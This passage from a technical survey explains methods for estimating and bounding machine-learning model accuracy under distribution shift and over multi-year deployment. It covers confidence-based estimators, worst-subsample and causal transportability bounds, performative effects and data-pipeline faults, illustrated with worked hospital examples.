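| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 16% |
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% |
| Original bound, logits | 15.3 points | 99% |
| Overlap-aware bound, logits | 11.9 points | 93% |
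| Original bound, no sampling term | 10.0 points | 68% |
| Overlap-aware bound, no sampling term | 9.4 points | 49% |

ATC was closest on average, but it overestimated accuracy in about seven cases out of ten. The overlap-aware bound was 3.4 points closer to the truth than the original bound, but it failed more often. Its extra condition would also be risky for the hospital, because all the older patients in year 4 resemble older patients in the source. The method would therefore largely ignore the group in which a new treatment had lowered accuracy.

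### The suitability filter

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) designed a statistical test for this in *Suitability Filter*. They take a separate set of labelled source records and compute twelve signals from the model's outputs, such as its confidence and the gap between its two highest scores. They then train a logistic regression on these signals to predict whether the model is right. The evaluator applies the regression to the source test data and the unlabelled target data to estimate the model's accuracy on each.

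The test starts from the assumption that the estimated accuracy has fallen by more than the margin m. If the test rejects this assumption at a chosen significance level, usually 5%, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which could mean that accuracy has fallen too far or that there are too few records to tell.

The error rate stays below 5% only if the estimated accuracies are correct on average in both populations, or if the evaluator knows how wrong they are and adjusts the margin. Suppose the hospital tolerates a ten-point fall in accuracy. The filter estimates a fall from 86% to 78% and, given enough records, returns "suitable", but accuracy has fallen to 72%. The target estimate is six points too high, so the margin should have been 10 − 6 = 4 points, and the result would have been "inconclusive". Pouget and colleagues suggest periodically collecting a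 small labelled sample from the target to measure this error.

They tested the filter on satellite images, cell images and online comments, with a margin of zero and no such adjustment. For satellite images from new periods, 92% of the decisions were correct, and the filter wrongly returned "suitable" in 1.8% of the cases where accuracy had fallen. For cell images from new experimental batches, the figures were 97.5% and 3.1%, though the second is very imprecise. Accuracy fell by more than three points in about 8,400 of the nearly 29,000 satellite trials, and the filter never returned "suitable" in those cases. The satellite trials reused 46 subsets of the data and three trained models, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials would. Pouget and colleagues intend the filter for covariate shift only.

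### Recent benchmarks, and the difference between images and tabular data

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares these estimators with a new one on 18 image benchmarks. The new estimator uses a second, general-purpose model trained on a wide range of images and captions. It adjusts that model's confidence to the scale of the original model's, combines the two models' predictions, and measures how well the original model agrees with the combined predictions. This can reveal mistakes that the original model makes confidently, provided the general-purpose model does not make them too.

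The new method's average error was 6.5 percentage points. The runner-up, COTT, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the expected mix of classes, averaged 6.7. Using a different general-purpose model raised the new method's error to 7.3, an increase larger than its lead over COTT. An error of 6.5 points is slightly larger than the gap between 78% and 72% in the hospital example.

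Averages over many benchmarks can hide problems with rare classes. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), average confidence after ordinary temperature scaling differed from true accuracy by 9.8 points on artificially altered heart scans. Scaling each class separately reduced the error to 4.4 points. This barely helped ATC, because its error was already 3.2 points.

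None of these comparisons used tabular data such as patient records or loan applications. In most image benchmarks, the label is close to a fixed function of the picture. Fog makes a photograph of a dog harder to classify, but the correct label is still "dog". P(Y|X) therefore changes little, and the main risk is that the model handles unfamiliar inputs badly, which may show in its confidence. In patient records, people with the same age and blood pressure can have different outcomes, and the proportion with each outcome, P(Y|X), can change when treatment does.

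Randomness in the outcome also weakens the error bounds. Rosenfeld and Garg treat the label as a fixed function of the input, the same in both populations. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) gives a more general bound that adds a term λ, the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve. For clear photographs, λ may be close to zero. But if no classifier of that type has a lower combined error than the hospital's model, which is wrong for 14% of source patients and 22% of target patients, λ is 14% + 22% = 36%. The bound on the target error is then at least 14% + 36% = 50%, too high to be useful. An evaluator also generally cannot estimate λ without target labels.

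A model's confidence can be a misleading guide to its accuracy when treatment improves. EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, provides an example. If a rule predicted survival for every patient and used EuroSCORE's probability of survival as its confidence, its average confidence would have fallen from 94.4% to 92.4% between 2001 and 2011, suggesting that it had become less accurate. Its accuracy would actually have risen from 95.9% to 97.2%.

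## Bounding performance when no target data exist yet

Before any target data exist, an evaluator can list the changes that seem possible and work out how the model would perform under the worst of them.

Suppose the hospital's planners expect the share of older patients to end up somewhere between 20% and 80%. If accuracy within each group holds, overall accuracy is lowest when the share is 80%:

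0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%.

If accuracy among older patients could also fall by up to ten points, the lowest possible overall accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

In general, the evaluator chooses a set of distributions that the target might follow and looks for the one with the highest expected loss:

worst-case loss = max R(f, Q), over all Q in the set.

The bound holds if the set contains the true target distribution, but the source data cannot show whether it does. A larger set is more likely to contain it but gives a more pessimistic bound. The worst case is obvious with two age groups, but with dozens of inputs the evaluator needs a practical way to describe the set and an algorithm to search it.

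### The worst subsample

Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the set of possible target populations by a fraction of the test data, 1 − α. Their method looks for the subset of that size on which the model performs worst and treats it as a sample from one such population.

The worst quarter of the hospital's 1,000 source patients, chosen by age alone, contains all 200 older patients and 50 of the younger ones. The model is wrong for 60 of the older patients and, on average, 5 of the younger ones, so the error rate is 65/250 = 26%. Accuracy is 74%, as before, because 80% of these patients are older. With a fraction of one quarter, any kind of case can become up to four times as common as in the source.

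The result depends heavily on which variables may define the subsample. If the method could pick patients freely by input and outcome, the worst 14% would consist entirely of the model's mistakes, and accuracy would be zero. The evaluator therefore sorts the variables into three sets:

- fixed variables Z, whose distribution stays the same;
- changeable variables W, whose distribution given Z may change;
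- dependent variables V, whose distribution given W and Z stays the same.

The joint distribution factors as P(Z) P(W|Z) P(V|W, Z), and only P(W|Z) changes. Covariate shift is the special case in which Z is empty and W contains all the inputs.

To keep the distribution of Z fixed, the method must take the same fraction of patients from each group that shares a value of Z. Suppose 20% of patients are older, and half the patients in each age group have had a blood test. The model is wrong for 5% of younger patients with a test and 15% without, and for 20% of older patients with a test and 40% without. To evaluate the effect of a change in testing, an evaluator fixes age and lets testing vary. The worst half then consists of the untested patients in both age groups, so the older share is still 20%, and accuracy is 80%. Without the constraint, the worst half would include every older patient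 and no tested younger ones. Accuracy would be only a point lower, at 79%, but the older share would double to 40%, which no change in testing policy could cause.

Fixing too few variables causes a similar problem. If sicker patients get more tests and severity is not in Z, a subsample with fewer tests will also have healthier patients. When there are no hidden confounders, the evaluator can avoid this by fixing every variable that W does not influence.

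### Computing and estimating the worst case

The method does not have to try every subsample. Let μ(W, Z) be the average loss for cases with given values of W and Z. Let η(Z) be the cut-off that separates the worst fraction 1 − α of cases with that Z from the rest. The worst-case loss is then

R = E[(μ(W, Z) − η(Z))₊ / (1 − α) + η(Z)],

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For the hospital's worst quarter, μ is 30% for older patients and 10% for younger ones. The cut-off η is 10%, because the quarter extends into the younger group. This gives 0.2 × 20% / 0.25 + 10% = 26%. Mathematicians call this the dual form of the problem: instead of choosing patients, one chooses the cut-offs that make the expression as small as possible.

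In practice the evaluator has to estimate μ and η, and putting the estimates straight into the formula can bias the result. The "debiased" estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues splits the data into several parts, estimates μ and η for each part from the others, and averages

(μ̂ − η̂)₊ / (1 − α) + η̂ + h(ℓ − μ̂) / (1 − α),

where h is 1 for cases with μ̂ above η̂ and 0 for the rest. As in the doubly robust estimator, the last term corrects the predicted losses with actual ones, here only within the worst subsample. If the loss model put the error rate among older patients at 25% instead of 30%, the first two terms would give only 22%, and the last would add the missing four points.

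Under fairly mild conditions, the error of this estimator shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and the method gives valid confidence intervals. But the correction works only if the loss model identifies the right patients. A model that smooths over a small group with many errors will leave that group out, so the worst case will look better than it is. Estimates for small fractions also need a lot of data. The 74% for the hospital depends mostly on 200 older patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 79%.

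### The sepsis model

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis in emergency departments. They held the patients' demographics and disease status fixed and let doctors' ordering of a laboratory test change. The evaluation data came from 10,000 patients at hospital A, where doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients. Doctors at hospital B, which had similar patients, ordered it for 23%.

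In the worst 39% subsample from hospital A, the ordering rate was also 23%. The model's accuracy at hospital B was lower than at hospital A and roughly equal to the estimate for that subsample. This is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of hospitals, and the researchers used hospital B's ordering rate to pick the fraction. An evaluator without data from hospital B would have had to guess the fraction. The close match is also partly luck, since the method gives only a lower bound on accuracy, subject to sampling error.

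Accuracy is a weak measure here because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis. The model could go from detecting 80% of sepsis cases to 40%, and accuracy would drop by less than one point.

The method also showed where the model might fail. In the worst subsamples, the link between having sepsis and having a test was weak, which suggests that the model would do badly in hospitals that test patients indiscriminately. A second sepsis model, trained with the surgery estimator, performed better in its own worst subsamples, and the difference was significant at fractions of 10% or less. The ordinary model beat qSOFA, a simple bedside score, on all the subsamples that were worst for the model. For a regulator, the comparison with qSOFA may be more useful than the bound, because it shows whether the model is still better than what doctors would otherwise use.

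### When the worst subsample is unrealistic

A fraction of the data is hard to translate into events at a hospital. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) uses an artificial example to show the problem. Half the patients are sick. Doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, so the order itself is a sign of disease. Test results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones. The model predicts "healthy" for anyone without a test and uses the test result for everyone else.

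The model's overall accuracy is 75%, but it varies widely between groups. The model is right for every untested healthy patient and wrong for every untested sick one. Among tested patients, it is right for about 93% of those who are sick but only 31% of those who are healthy, because it treats a test order as evidence of disease.

When disease status is held fixed and test ordering can change, the worst 20% of patients must include 20% of the healthy and 20% of the sick. Because 27% of healthy patients had a test and 27% of sick patients did not, the method can select only tested healthy patients and untested sick ones. The result represents a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, where the model is right about 16% of the time. In the worst half, doctors test 54% of the healthy and 46% of the sick, and accuracy rises only to 53%.

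A bound of 16% is mathematically correct but useless to a hospital, since no doctor would behave that way. The evaluator can adjust only one number, and cannot use it to exclude this unrealistic behavior while keeping realistic changes in the set.

### Bounded changes to a named mechanism

Thams and colleagues instead ask the evaluator to state how a mechanism might change and by how much. The probability that doctors order a test depends on age A and disease Y. Write its log odds as η(A, Y), which can be any function. (This η has nothing to do with the cut-off above.) After the change, the log odds are

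η(A, Y) + δ₀ + δ₁Y.

Here δ₀ raises or lowers testing for everyone, and δ₁ adds a further change for sick patients only. The evaluator sets limits on both numbers, looks at the worst case, and asks people who know the hospital whether it could happen. If not, the evaluator tightens the limits and repeats the search. Thams and colleagues go through three rounds:

| Allowed change | Worst case | Accuracy |
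|---|---|---|
| Any δ₀ and δ₁ | all healthy and no sick patients have the test | 16% |
| Any δ₀, with δ₁ between −1 and 1 | nobody has the test | 50% |
| δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05, with δ₁ = 0 | overall testing falls from 50% to 30% | 69% |

In the last row, testing falls from 73% to 49% among the sick and from 27% to 11% among the healthy, which a budget cut could plausibly cause.

Each round of this procedure can only improve the bound, and the experts see the accuracy along with the scenario, so they may keep rejecting scenarios until they reach a figure they like. Showing them only the testing rates would be safer. Thams and colleagues warn that a bound can give false confidence if the specified changes leave out important real ones.

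For any given change, the evaluator can reweight the source losses as before, but the importance weights now come from an assumption about the target and not from target records. With O = 1 for a test and O = 0 for none, and s = δ₀ + δ₁Y, the weight of a patient is

w = exp(sO) × (1 + exp(η)) / (1 + exp(η + s)).

In the last row of the table, an untested sick patient has a weight of 1.9, which is the new probability of having no test (51%) divided by the old one (27%). The same approach works for any yes-or-no or categorical variable, and for many continuous ones, such as normally distributed variables whose mean may shift. If several mechanisms change at once, their weights multiply. The 66% figure for the ageing hospital combines two changes this way, one in the age mix and one in how the disease relates to the inputs among older patients.

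Choosing which probabilities to hold fixed still requires causal knowledge. Suppose the evaluator changes P(O|Y) and keeps the distribution of age and test result given O and Y fixed. The calculation works, but it implies that a new testing policy changes the patients' ages.

### A quadratic shortcut

Finding the worst δ by trying different weights is difficult when there are many parameters. The search can get stuck, and large weights make the estimates noisy. It then tends to settle on a change that looks harmful only by chance. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the expected loss by a quadratic function of δ:

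R(δ) ≈ R(0) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The vector g and the matrix H describe how the loss starts to change as δ moves away from zero, and both can come from source data alone. For a yes-or-no variable W with causes Z, and one δ that applies to everybody,

g = E[cov(ℓ, W | Z)] and H = E[cov(ℓ, (W − E[W|Z])² | Z)].

The evaluator estimates them by using Z to predict both the loss and W, then averaging products of the prediction errors. A specialised algorithm can quickly find the maximum of the quadratic over all δ up to a chosen length λ.

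In the laboratory example, R(0) is 25.2%, g is −0.024 and H is 0.074. At δ₀ = −1.05, the approximation gives an error rate of 31.8%, and the exact value is 31.2%. At δ₀ = −3, it gives 66%, but the exact value is 45%, so the approximation is suitable only for moderate changes. Thams and colleagues prove an upper bound on the approximation error. The bound grows with the square of δ and depends on how much the relation between W and the loss changes as the shift grows from 0 to δ.

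They tested it on a classifier that tells men from women in photographs. To be able to check the answers, they used a neural network to generate artificial faces from nine attributes, such as age, baldness and lipstick. They let the mechanisms of all the attributes except sex change, which took 31 parameters, and repeated the search on 100 sets of validation data. The classifier's original accuracy was 91.2%. The table gives average accuracy under the worst changes that each search found:

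| Limit λ | Quadratic search: true accuracy | Quadratic search: estimate | Weighting search: true accuracy | Weighting search: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

With λ = 2, the quadratic search found a more harmful change than weighting did in 96% of the trials, and it took a hundredth of a second, compared with about two seconds for weighting. In a typical result, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women with lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. None of 400 random changes of the same size was as harmful.

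For larger changes, the best approach is to find the worst case with the quadratic and then estimate its accuracy by weighting. With λ = 10, this combination gave 62.5%, close to the true 64.8%. But accuracy was only 59.6% under another allowed change, found by weighting. The quadratic search therefore missed the worst case by at least five points, so its result at that size shows a bad scenario but does not bound performance.

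The experiment let only the attributes change, so the set of shifts it considered would not include a new camera that altered how the same face looks in a photograph.

### Searching every causal model that fits

Both of these methods need a number for the size of the change. The method of Jalaldoust and colleagues needs only labelled data from one or more source populations and a selection diagram, which marks the mechanisms that may differ. They consider every causal model that agrees with the diagram and reproduces the source data, and take the classifier's largest error across the resulting target populations. They call this problem partial transportability.

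The smallest example, called the bow model, has two yes-or-no variables, an arrow from X to Y, and a hidden confounder that influences both. Suppose X is whether a patient takes a drug and Y is whether the disease returns. The classifier predicts a relapse for patients who don't take the drug and no relapse for those who do. Of the two source populations, the first shares the target's mechanism for relapse, and the second shares the target's mechanism for taking the drug. The classifier is wrong for 9.5% of patients in the first source and 5.5% in the second.

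However complicated the hidden causes are, there are only four types of patient. Some never relapse, some always do, some relapse only without the drug, and some relapse only with it. Each patient also either takes the drug or doesn't, which makes eight combinations, so eight probabilities are enough to describe a population. The search looks for the target with the highest error, subject to these constraints:

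1. The probabilities for each source must reproduce its records.
2. The four types are as common in the target as in the first source.
3. Taking the drug is as common in the target as in the second source, where 14% of patients take it.

The error and the constraints are all linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, which can be solved exactly. It is small enough to solve by hand. In the first source, 72.25% of patients take the drug and stay well, and 18.25% don't take it and relapse. The classifier is wrong for the other 9.5%.

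One explanation of these records is that the drug works. If 90.5% of patients relapse only without it, the classifier will be right for all of them in the target too. But perhaps the drug does nothing. The 72.25% would have stayed well anyway, the 18.25% would have relapsed anyway, and doctors happened to give the drug to the first group. The records fit both explanations equally well. Under the second, doctors in the target could give the drug only to patients who will relapse regardless. The classifier would then be wrong for those 14% and for all the 72.25% who stay well without it. The remaining 9.5% could be patients who relapse only with the drug, for whom the classifier is always wrong. The worst-case error is therefore

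72.25% + 14% + 9.5% = 95.75%.

Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case error of about 18% and conclude that the classifier performs well even in the worst case, but the linear program they print does not support this. Their figure is close to the 19% that would follow if P(Y|X) were the same in the target as in the first source, which the diagram does not guarantee. They obtained the 18% with a gradient search, which improves a solution step by step and may have stopped before reaching the maximum.

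Their results for the example with three classifiers show the same problem. The search found a worst-case error of 90% for the classifier that uses W, but the error can reach 100% because the diagram allows a target in which W is always the opposite of the hidden cause. For the classifier that uses Z, they report 5%, but the error can reach 10%. Stopping a search early is dangerous here because it makes a model look safer than it is.

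### The neural version and its experiments

The exact method becomes impractical with more variables. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes can depend on them in more than four billion ways. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore represent mechanisms by neural networks. Their algorithm, Neural-TR, works as follows:

1. Drop every variable that does not influence the outcome or the classifier's inputs, directly or indirectly.
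2. Divide the rest into groups linked by hidden confounders.
3. If some source shares all the mechanisms of a group with the target, learn that group from the source and keep it fixed.
4. For the remaining groups, train networks for all the populations together. Populations that share a mechanism share its network. The training rewards the networks for fitting the source data and for increasing the classifier's error in the target.

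With unlimited data and a search that finds the true maximum, the bound is the tightest possible. The third step makes the search much smaller, and in some problems it leaves little to search.

In one such problem, a classifier has to tell whether a handwritten digit in a coloured image is at least five. The colour matches the label in 90% of images in one source and 80% in the other, and only the mechanism for colour may change. An ordinary classifier had a worst-case error of about 95%, because a target can reverse the colours. Two training methods meant to make classifiers more robust reduced this to 90% and 65%. A classifier given only grey images had a worst-case error of 25%. These figures are more credible than those for the drug example, because the only unknowns are how often each label comes with each colour.

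In a simulated example about Alzheimer's disease, the mechanism that determines blood pressure could change. Models that used blood pressure did no better than chance in the worst case, while a model that used a symptom of the disease did better. An evaluator could use such results to choose between models even if the exact bounds are doubtful.

A related algorithm, presented in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025), derives formulas for bounds instead of searching for the bounds. It bounds the effects of actions rather than the error of a predictive model.

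### How large a change to allow

A selection diagram doesn't limit how far a marked mechanism may change. Suppose the hospital marks both the age mix and the disease mechanism among older patients, and assumes only that the older share is at most 80%. The model could then be wrong for every older patient, so the lower limit on its accuracy is 0.2 × 90% = 18%. The limit of 66% requires the further assumption that accuracy among older patients falls by no more than ten points.

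It helps to calculate the bound for several limits. For the hospital, the lowest possible accuracy is:

| Largest older share | Older patients' accuracy unchanged | Falls by up to 5 points | Falls by up to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 82% | 80% | 78% |
| 60% | 78% | 75% | 72% |
| 80% | 74% | 70% | 66% |

The hospital can also start from the accuracy it needs and calculate how large the share of older patients can become. If it needs 80% accuracy, that share can rise to 50% if accuracy among older patients stays the same, but only to 33% if that accuracy may fall by ten points. This limit is often easier to discuss than a worst case, because planners may have a firm view on whether half the patients will soon be over 65. The hospital can also monitor the share against the limit once the model is in use.

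To choose a fraction for the worst-subsample method, the evaluator can try several and check what each implies, such as the share of patients who have a test. The right fraction is the one at which this share reaches the most extreme value that seems realistic. Subbaswamy and colleagues did this with hospital B's ordering rate, and rates from other hospitals could also be used. Past changes in the hospital's own records are another guide, though a new treatment or an epidemic can cause a larger change than any on record. Even a generous limit on the size of the change does not cover kinds of patient missing from the source data, because the two methods that reweight those data can only make existing cases more or less common.

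Whether a bound is too wide depends on the decision. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* calls an interval for a probability informative if it is narrower than 0 to 1. By that standard, a worst-case error of 95.75% is informative, even though a coin toss has an expected error of only 50% on any yes-or-no question. A hospital that needs 80% accuracy could not approve the model on a lower limit of 66%. The model might still meet the requirement, since its accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 86% under the same assumptions. If another model had a lower limit of 75% under the same changes, the bounds would give the hospital a reason to prefer it.

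When a bound is too wide, the evaluator should find out which assumption is widening it. Ruling out any fall in accuracy among older patients would raise the limit from 66% to 74%, and capping the older share at 60% would raise it to 72%. Doing both would raise it to 78%, which is still not enough. Tightening the limits further without new evidence would only hide the uncertainty. In the drug example, a randomized trial would show whether the drug works, which no amount of source data of the same kind could do.

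A few labels from the target can also help. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) trains models on a small labelled target sample but considers only outcome distributions that fit the diagram and the source data. In its simulation, this gave lower error than training on the target sample alone, but the advantage disappeared as the sample grew.

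## Projecting performance over several years

A hospital that plans to use a model for four years needs a prediction for each year, and so it also needs a forecast of each year's patients. The evaluator works through four steps:

1. Decide which parts of the distribution will change, and forecast them for each year, for example from population projections or admission records.
2. Hold the stable mechanisms fixed at their values in the source data.
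3. Calculate the expected loss for each year.
4. Repeat the calculation over the plausible range of forecasts.

Under covariate shift, the third step is

R̂ₜ = Σₓ P̂ₜ(x) h(x),

where P̂ₜ(x) is the forecast distribution of the inputs in year t and h(x) is the average loss at x in the source. Only the first factor changes from year to year. Under label shift, the evaluator forecasts the frequency of the outcome and keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed. For the infection test, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, a rise in the infected share from 10% to 30% in four equal steps takes accuracy from 89% to 88.5%, 88%, 87.5% and 87%.

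In the ageing hospital, the share of older patients starts at 20% and rises by ten points a year. If accuracy within each age group stays fixed, overall accuracy falls from 84% to 78%, as before. Now suppose that accuracy among older patients falls by 2.5 points a year, reaching 60% in year 4.

| Year | Older share | Predicted accuracy | 95% interval | True accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
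| 1 | 30% | 84% | 81.5–86.5% | 83.25% | 0.75 points |
| 2 | 40% | 82% | 79–85% | 80% | 2 points |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 76–84% | 76.25% | 3.75 points |
| 4 | 60% | 78% | 73–83% | 72% | 6 points |
| Average | 45% | 81% | 77–85% | 77.9% | 3.1 points |

The error in each year is the older share multiplied by the accuracy lost in that group. Both grow, so the error is eight times as large in year 4 as in year 1. The error is also hard to notice early, because the hospital would need nearly 10,000 labelled patients in year 1 for a gap of 0.75 points to equal two standard errors. If the hospital requires 80% accuracy, the model is projected to meet the requirement through year 3, but it actually falls below it after year 2.

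### Carrying the uncertainty forward

The intervals in the table combine two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from the original test, which included only 200 older patients. The model's 70% accuracy on them has a standard error of 3.2 points, which matters more as that group grows. Together with the smaller uncertainty about younger patients, this results in a standard error for overall accuracy of 1.2 points in year 1 and 2.0 in year 4.

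The other kind of uncertainty comes from the forecast. If the predicted growth of ten points a year has a standard error of two points, the older share is uncertain by two points in year 1 and eight in year 4. Each extra point of older patients lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, so the forecast contributes standard errors of 0.4 and 1.6 points. For each year, the total is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors from the two kinds of uncertainty, which is 1.3 points in year 1 and 2.6 in year 4.

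The result depends on which part of the forecast is uncertain. If the hospital knew the trend but each year added an independent error of two points, the errors would partly cancel, and the older share would be uncertain by only four points in year 4.

All four yearly predictions rely on the same 200 older patients and the same growth rate, so they tend to be too high or too low together. The standard error of the four-year average is 1.9 points. An evaluator who treated the years as independent would calculate 1.0, making the interval about half as wide as it should be.

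These intervals still assume stability. An evaluator who doubts that assumption can suppose instead that accuracy among older patients falls by between 0 and 2.5 points a year. Even without the other uncertainties, the prediction for year 1 then ranges only from 83.25% to 84%, but the prediction for year 4 ranges from 72% to 78%.

The trend can't continue indefinitely either, because at ten points a year the older share would reach 100% in year 8. For a long projection, the evaluator needs a forecast that levels off.

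### Changes in practice, policy and definitions

A longer projection gives a supposedly stable mechanism more time to change. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict suicide attempts within a year from the records of mental health patients at a Boston hospital group. The records run from 2005 to 2021, a period in which American hospitals moved to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes and, later, the pandemic began. Diagnosis codes supply some of the models' inputs and define the outcome, so a new coding system can change both P(X) and P(Y|X) even if the patients are the same.

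Xiong and colleagues replace strict stability with a weaker assumption. They fit a separate model to each past period and treat weighted mixtures of these models as plausible futures. They discard mixtures that predict recent outcomes poorly, then train a new model to do as well as possible under the worst remaining mixture. An evaluator could similarly project performance from mixtures of past years. If accuracy among the hospital's older patients had varied between 68% and 72% in past years, mixtures of those years would give an overall accuracy of 76.8% to 79.2% in year 4. But this range would not account for a new treatment that lowers accuracy in the group to 60%, because nothing like it has happened before.

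Definitions can also change in the middle of a dataset. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* reviews ten studies that use children's records from 2010 to 2018. Specialists published a new definition of sepsis in 2016, so "sepsis" may not mean the same thing in all of these studies. None of the ten trained a model on earlier years and tested it on later ones, so they don't show how quickly a model goes out of date. The database shifts each patient's dates to protect privacy, which makes this hard to study.

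A projection can remain accurate despite many small changes if they offset each other. In the Polish intensive-care records, *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between periods. Yet the model kept its discrimination and mainly overestimated the risk of death. The paper calls this level drift, which re-estimating the baseline risk can correct. In structural drift, the input weights have changed so much that the model needs refitting. Under level drift, a projection of the AUC could be right while a projection of calibration would be wrong.

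Gradual changes leave a trend that an evaluator can extend, but sudden shocks do not. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of American veterans, separates the two by comparing risk scores from 2016 with those from 2018 to capture gradual change before the pandemic, and scores from 2019 with those from 2020 to capture the shock of the pandemic itself.

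### Effects of the model's own use

People act on a model's predictions, and their actions can change the outcomes. Researchers call this performative prediction. The expected loss after deployment is R(f, P_f), where P_f is the distribution that results from using the model f. The original test data usually come from before anyone used the model.

Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to have a heart attack within a year. Without treatment, 100 of these 200 would have one, and so would 40 of the other 800. The model is right for 100 + 760 = 860 patients, or 86%. Doctors then give all the flagged patients a drug that prevents half of their heart attacks. The model is now right for 50 + 760 = 810 patients, or 81%. It still identifies the same people, but its measured accuracy has fallen by five points because doctors used its predictions to prevent 50 heart attacks.

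Accuracy can also rise when using the model does harm. For example, a lender might have a model with the same figures for defaults. If the lender charges the 200 flagged borrowers more interest, and the higher payments push 20 more of them into default, the model's accuracy rises from 86% to 88%.

To project these effects, the evaluator has to include the action in the causal graph. For the heart attack model, the evaluator could assume that P(Y | X, treatment) is stable, take the effect of the drug from a trial, and forecast how often doctors will prescribe it. If they treat 25% of flagged patients in year 1, 50% in year 2, 75% in year 3 and all of them in year 4, accuracy will be 84.75%, 83.5%, 82.25% and 81%. The evaluator can't estimate how doctors will respond from records made before deployment.

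*Beyond P-Values* (2026) suggests that clinicians' reactions to a model may also worsen its calibration over time. In its example, a model that gives flagged patients a 50% risk of a heart attack is well calibrated before doctors use it. Once doctors use it and give these patients a drug, only 25% have a heart attack. Retraining on the new records without accounting for the drug would be dangerous, because the new model would give these patients a 25% risk and doctors might stop treating the people who need the drug most.

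### Broken data pipelines

A projection can fail if the software that prepares the inputs breaks, even when the patients and their care have not changed. Leest and colleagues studied this problem with a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged users who cancel) with recall (the share of cancelling users whom the model flags).

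In one scenario, they increased the share of users with low activity. In another, they set recorded activity to zero for a random half of the users to simulate a failed join, in which the software can't match users to their listening records. A third scenario combined both changes. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score for three methods. The third, optimal transport, matches new records to labelled old ones and assumes that the inputs have moved while the outcomes have stayed the same.

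| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users with low activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exactly right when the population changed, but worse than assuming no change when the join failed. In the old data, users with zero recorded activity were inactive, and many of them cancelled. After the fault, many users with a recorded zero were still listening and had no plans to leave, but reweighting treated them like the inactive users in the old data. The fault had changed the relation between recorded activity and cancellation, though not the relation between true activity and cancellation.

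Leest and colleagues address this by reproducing the fault in the labelled data. If the join has failed for half of the new users, they blank out the same fields for half of the old ones, then reweight using only inputs that the fault hasn't affected. In tests on the streaming data with missing inputs, the average error in estimated accuracy was 13.5 points when they assumed no change, 4.9 with ordinary reweighting and 3.0 with the combined method. The conditions favoured the method because the researchers created the faults themselves and, in the main tests, assumed that engineers had identified them all. In a twelve-week illustration, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. Performance fell that week even without the simulated faults.

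These tests assess current performance and do not forecast it. An evaluator can't predict from trends in the data that a join will fail in year 3, and can only allow for the possibility. If a serious fault has a 10% chance of occurring in any given year, the chance of at least one in four years is 34%.

### Measured decline

Many studies of performance over long periods record the decline but do not test whether anyone could have forecast it. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) organises such measurements in a temporal drift matrix, in which each row is a model trained on all data up to a certain date and each column is a test period. The diagonal shows each model's performance on held-out data from its last training period, and the cells to the right of the diagonal show its performance in later periods. The paper measures decay as the average of the diagonal minus the average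 of all the cells to its right, with the sign reversed for measures where lower is better.

They applied this to three datasets. On American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, the larger convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns, were about 93% accurate in the period they were trained on and 79% accurate in later periods. The accuracy of the smallest simple network fell only from 69% to 62%. On Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, the models that predicted star ratings best at first also deteriorated most. Most models that classified scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 by subject lost about three points of AUC.

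These figures aren't annual rates of decline, because the average mixes one-period gaps with gaps of decades. Later test periods also carry more weight, since every earlier model contributes a cell for them. Harder data in later periods would inflate the measured decay.

The ratio of old to new accuracy that Iovine and colleagues use shows roughly how large this effect can be. Around 1970, one model had an accuracy of about 99% on school portraits from its own period and 77% on later ones. The ratio was close to 90%, so newly trained models would have reached only about 86% on the later portraits. Harder data therefore account for roughly 13 of the 22 points lost, and the model's age for the other nine.

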